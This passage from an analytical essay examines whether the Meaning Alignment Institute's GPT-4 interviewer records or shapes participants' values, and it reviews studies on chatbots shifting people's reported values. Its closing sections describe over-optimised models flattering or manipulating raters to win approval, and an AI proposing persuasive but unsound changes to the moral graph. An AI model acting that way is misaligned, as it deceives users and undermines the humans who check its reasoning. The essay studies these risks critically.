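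They also make the interview sound more effective than the published transcript does. They write that people who began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" came to attend to things like the girl's "personal relationship with faith and conscience". The one printed interview that begins this way produced the card "Religious Adherence". The phrase about faith and conscience is much closer to the card that beat "Religious Adherence", although another participant with a similar opening may have written the winning card.

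No title among the Meaning Alignment Institute's most popular posts up to February 2026 announces a global study or a second graph built from interviews. Edelman and colleagues still list it as an open question whether methods like MGE can work with larger and more diverse populations.

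## Whether the interview records values or shapes them

In August 2023, two months before it reported on the pilot, the Meaning Alignment Institute published a list of ways its process could go wrong. The first was "leading the witness". To keep discussions from becoming ideological, the design limits the vocabulary of debate and gives each participant a chatbot to help them structure their thoughts. The institute warned that the chatbot could inspire cards that don't represent a person's true position, or even plant false values that serve whoever runs the system.

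The institute also gave two warnings about who would do well in the interview. One was "UX bias", where the system might work better for Europeans and Americans than for Nigerians. Europeans and Americans might get better cards because they spoke better English or had more education, or Nigerians might get frustrated and leave. The institute also expected an "introspection bias", because describing a value takes more self-examination than stating a preference.

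The Meaning Alignment Institute said it would collect data on these problems, but the pilot provided little. The institute's October 2023 report breaks results down by party, mentions similar convergence across age and gender, and leaves income for later. It doesn't compare participants by education, first language or skill at introspection. These warnings are most relevant to the roughly 15 of 500 participants who never reached a card, but Klingefjord and colleagues don't describe those participants. They do acknowledge that the interview hasn't yet been shown to work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

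An uneven interview would also distort the moral graph. Someone who can describe in detail what they pay attention to gives GPT-4 more material, so their card may look wiser to other participants and rank higher as a result. GPT-4 writes all the cards, which evens out the prose, but it can't supply missing details without making them up. Comparing the ranks of cards from people with different levels of education would be a simple first check.

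### Why approval doesn't settle the question

The project has several safeguards against the chatbot steering participants' answers. Participants can edit the card, and nearly all of them endorse the result. The chatbot also asks about choices they have actually made, which are hard to describe with a borrowed slogan. The October report adds that an outside group could audit how the chats became cards.

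The questions about real choices mainly protect against influences from before the interview. They may keep a political campaign's slogan out of the graph, but they do less to protect against leading questions during the interview, because someone can tell a true story and still accept the chatbot's account of what it means.

Editing helps only if people notice what is wrong. The woman in the printed interview objected that her card applied to every religion, but not that it included feelings of "loyalty and blessing", which she had never mentioned. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report how many participants asked for changes, or what they changed.

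According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's October report, people felt the cards represented what they care about "even more than their prior responses". But none of the survey results in the report compares a card with the participant's opening answer. The closest is the question about whether the process clarified people's thinking, and people might well say yes to that if the chatbot had given them a new idea they liked.

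Suppose a participant first says that the girl should see her pastor, and ends up with a card about finding wise mentors. She may have cared about mentors all along and mentioned the pastor as an example of one. She may think the card is close enough and want to finish a paid study. Or she may never have thought about mentors until the chatbot brought them up, and now find the idea appealing. In all three cases she would say that the card represents her, and in the last she would be sincere.

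It isn't necessarily a failure if the interview changes a participant's mind, as a conversation with a thoughtful friend might. Klingefjord and colleagues believe that people's values "change productively over time", and they designed the moral graph to map this kind of learning. But they present the cards as the values of the American public. If GPT-4 supplied many of the ideas, the cards would partly reflect GPT-4's values, and agreement between participants would be weaker evidence of shared values because they had all talked to the same model.

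Researchers would need a second measurement to tell these explanations apart, which the pilot didn't have. GPT-4 interviewed everyone, and the paper reports no comparison with another model, a different prompt or a human interviewer. It also reports no repeat interviews and no test of whether a card predicts its owner's later choices. The Pol.is studies came closest to a comparison, but they replaced the entire process, so they can't isolate the interviewer's influence.

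A reader on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI alignment, raised a broader version of this point under the 2024 paper's announcement post, *New paper on aligning AI with human values*. The reader's biggest question was whether the researchers had data on how sensible changes to the process affected the results. The paper contains no such data for the interview.

In a simple experiment, researchers could interview the same people twice, a few weeks apart, with a different model or a trained human the second time. The main result would be how often a person's two cards matched, judged by the project's existing criteria for whether two cards express the same value. If they rarely matched, the card would depend heavily on who conducted the interview or when.

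Researchers could test the cards by asking participants which of several replies to a new question they prefer. A participant's own card should predict that choice better than a card from someone who started with the same opinion. In October 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned a similar test, in which it would generate replies from the cards and check whether users felt the replies expressed their values as they had meant them.

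### What a short chat can do to the values people report

Two studies from 2026 are relevant, although neither tested this interview. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked whether a chatbot can shift people's reported values even when it isn't trying to. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, somebody has been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner likes where they live now. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and filled in a values questionnaire.

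The conditions differed only for the second dilemma. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think, but not to recommend a decision or advocate any values.

The main outcome was the weight people gave to personal concerns, such as achievement and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and caring for others. On a questionnaire with a six-point scale, those who had chatted moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal concerns than those who had only read. Scores at the start had a standard deviation of 0.84, so the difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, about as large as the effects of exercises designed to change people's values. By the third dilemma, which nobody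 discussed with a chatbot, the difference had almost disappeared.

Rahman and colleagues asked participants to rate the chatbot on seven measures, including trust, likeability and response quality. Together, these ratings explained only 7.5% of the variation in how far participants shifted, which could easily be chance (p = 0.131). This is a problem for any defence of the interview based on participants' satisfaction with it.

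Timing also matters, because the MGE pilot collected the card, the participant's approval and the judgments about wiser values in one short sitting. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the effect faded over a task that took about six minutes. If the MGE interview has a similar effect, the pilot measured people's values while that effect was still strong. Rahman and colleagues give much the same warning about systems that elicit values through a language model, and suggest measuring values before the conversation, measuring them separately, or checking again after a delay.

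We can't assume their result holds for MGE. Their chatbots suggested considerations about a stranger's problem, whereas GPT-4 mostly asked participants about their own lives, which may leave less room for influence. On the other hand, their participants described their own values on a standard questionnaire, while in MGE the chatbot writes the description. Their conversations also took a few minutes longer than reading the summary, so some of the shift may have come from extra time to think. Every dilemma set personal concerns against social ones, so we can't infer from the study which way an interview about abortion would push people.

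A chatbot with a goal may have a more lasting effect. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people chatted for five minutes with a bot instructed to shift their moral judgments. The change lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. The MGE interview falls somewhere between these two kinds of chat. The interviewer doesn't argue for either side on abortion, but it tries to move people from a slogan to something others could relate to.

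### When people read a model's account of themselves

Participants in the pilot also had to judge a fluent description of their own values. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied how people react to such descriptions. Twenty people in their twenties texted a chatbot called Day about everyday life for around a month. A language model then used the messages to predict each person's answers to a 57-item values questionnaire, which they had also completed themselves.

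The model matched 30.1% of the answers exactly and came within one point on a six-point scale for 63.6%. Random guessing would come within one point at most half the time, so the model had learned something about these people, but not much. When participants compared the two profiles without knowing which was which, 15 preferred the one based on their own answers and 5 preferred the model's.

Participants then read the model's reasons. One man had rated the importance of his country being secure and stable at 5 out of 6. The model had predicted 2, because the subject had never come up in his chats. After reading this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's judgment. Others resisted, including a man who laughed at the model's claim that he didn't care about being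 wealthy, which was based partly on his mention of a cheap kebab.

Some changes of mind were improvements. One woman realised from the model's answers that she had misread several survey questions. Another participant thought that Koreans tend to pick the middle of a scale, and that the model's bolder answers might suit her better. So a person who accepts the model's description hasn't necessarily been misled, and a questionnaire isn't a perfect standard.

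Still, these people could compare the model's answers with their own questionnaire answers, which participants in MGE can't do. An interviewer has one advantage over the model in this study because it can ask about a subject that hasn't come up. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own networks, so we can't tell from it how common this kind of deference is.

The warning about culture may be relevant here, because the model tended to overestimate how much participants valued directing their own lives and to underestimate how much they valued tradition. If GPT-4 makes the same errors when it interviews people, its cards would be least accurate for religious and traditional people. Testing this would mean interviewing such people in their own language and asking members of their communities to check the cards against the transcripts.

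### Is the agreement built in?

The interview would leave some things out by design even if it recorded everyone's values perfectly. Klingefjord and colleagues don't count ideological statements as values, meaning those that aim to justify one social or political arrangement over another. The process also filters out the goals of groups, and the chatbot looks for a more relatable motive instead. Given these exclusions, it would not be surprising if the resulting cards rarely conflicted.

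Klingefjord and colleagues say they had to leave out an unresolved conflict only about 4% of the time, but this figure covers only conflicts between finished cards. They explain it mainly by saying that many conflicts are illusory, because one of the two "values" is really a slogan. The agreement they find is therefore partly a result of how they define values. The figure would not persuade someone who thinks the slogans express the real disagreement.

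On abortion, a values card can leave out the claim a person is making. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child is making a claim about what happens to the child, and if the claim is true, it matters far more than how the girl reaches her decision. To that person, a card that asks ChatGPT to help the girl follow her conscience isn't neutral. Few people would offer the same help to somebody wondering whether to harm a newborn. "Her body, her choice" is also a claim, about who has the right to decide, and a card about having to live with one's decisions leaves it out.

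The Meaning Alignment Institute concedes part of this in a footnote to its October 2023 report: "There is not always an underlying value beneath a rule." When there isn't one, the chatbot "tends to find something else that really matters to the user". The participant may sincerely endorse the resulting card, but the card doesn't explain their original opinion. Klingefjord and colleagues similarly note that people can adopt an ideology because of peer pressure or for the sense of a shared cause. Two people with opposite rules could end up with compatible cards without discussing what they disagreed about.

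There is a reasonable case for this filtering, because ChatGPT has to answer the girl even if the country never agrees about abortion. People on both sides might agree that it should be honest with her and help her find support, and finding that agreement would be useful. But they would be agreeing on only part of a good reply, which gives us little reason to think that their remaining disagreement is an illusion.

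The Meaning Alignment Institute replies that its method isn't meant for every kind of dispute. In a section of its August 2023 design called "When Not to Use It", the institute distinguishes between using democracy to find a solution that works for everyone and using it to decide who wins and who loses. It designed the process for the first purpose and deliberately filters out questions of the second kind. It considers this acceptable if most problems have a solution both sides could accept.

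The institute also proposed a way to detect disputes over power. When two groups are fighting over power, each will claim that its value is the wiser one, so their arrows will point in opposite directions and form cycles in the graph. The system would remove those arrows, erase the related votes and leave the dispute to some other method.

This works only for conflicts that reach the graph. If the interview has already turned a group's demand into a card about protecting one's community, there may be nothing left to form a cycle. Whether a cycle forms also depends on how the arrows are drawn. In the August design, each participant's judgment was a separate arrow, so two opposed groups would automatically produce a cycle. Under the 2024 paper's majority rule, they might not. If seven members of a large group and three members of a small one judge the same pair of cards, and each side favours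 its own card, the result is a single arrow toward the large group's card and no cycle. The stricter rule in the October report might discard that arrow, if three out of ten counts as a substantial minority.

This matters because the institute wanted the process to resist misuse by "the numerous against minorities". Finding only one small cycle is therefore weak evidence that the pilot's questions contained no win-lose conflicts. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that their process has no way to resolve cycles, and they suggest voting or splitting into separate personalised models. Splitting would give up the project's original goal of one model that everybody could consider wise.

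### Would a model follow the cards too literally?

A model trained to spark curiosity, and rewarded whenever users said they felt curious, might learn to flatter people into saying so. This is over-optimisation, in which a system pursues a measurable stand-in so hard that it no longer does what the developers wanted. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that the moral graph reduces the risk. Each value applies only in certain contexts, so a model is less likely to pursue any one of them everywhere, and they think attentional policies are closer to what people care about than goals or preferences are. They accept that over-optimisation could still happen within a single context.

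In the LessWrong discussion of *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a reader objected to the second argument. The reader argued that if developers heavily optimised a model's text for high human ratings on particular values, the usual problems would return, including an incentive to manipulate the raters. On this view, the method gets good results because a language model that has learned from ordinary human writing reads a card and tries moderately hard to follow it. The reader also held that the cards' format mainly determines how much people spell out and how much they leave to the model's common sense.

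I find this objection convincing as a point about the format. "Moments when the user's eyes light up with interest" is more specific than "curiosity", but a model could learn to fake either. The reader concluded that developers of more capable systems would have to ask explicitly for moderate effort, and that they should be wary of letting an AI propose changes to the graph because the process could become a feedback loop.

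The Meaning Alignment Institute hopes that a superintelligent AI could one day add values and arrows to the moral graph for humans to check. Its October report sets three conditions. The AI must not be able to produce good-sounding arguments for arbitrary changes, humans must still be able to check its reasoning, and a series of sound steps must not lead to a biased or bizarre graph. The stories that GPT-4 wrote for the pilot already give some reason to worry about the first condition.

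The interviewer could have the same problem if developers trained it to get more cards approved. It could learn to write cards that people find flattering, and approval would then be even weaker evidence that a card is accurate. The pilot used GPT-4 with a prompt and without this training.
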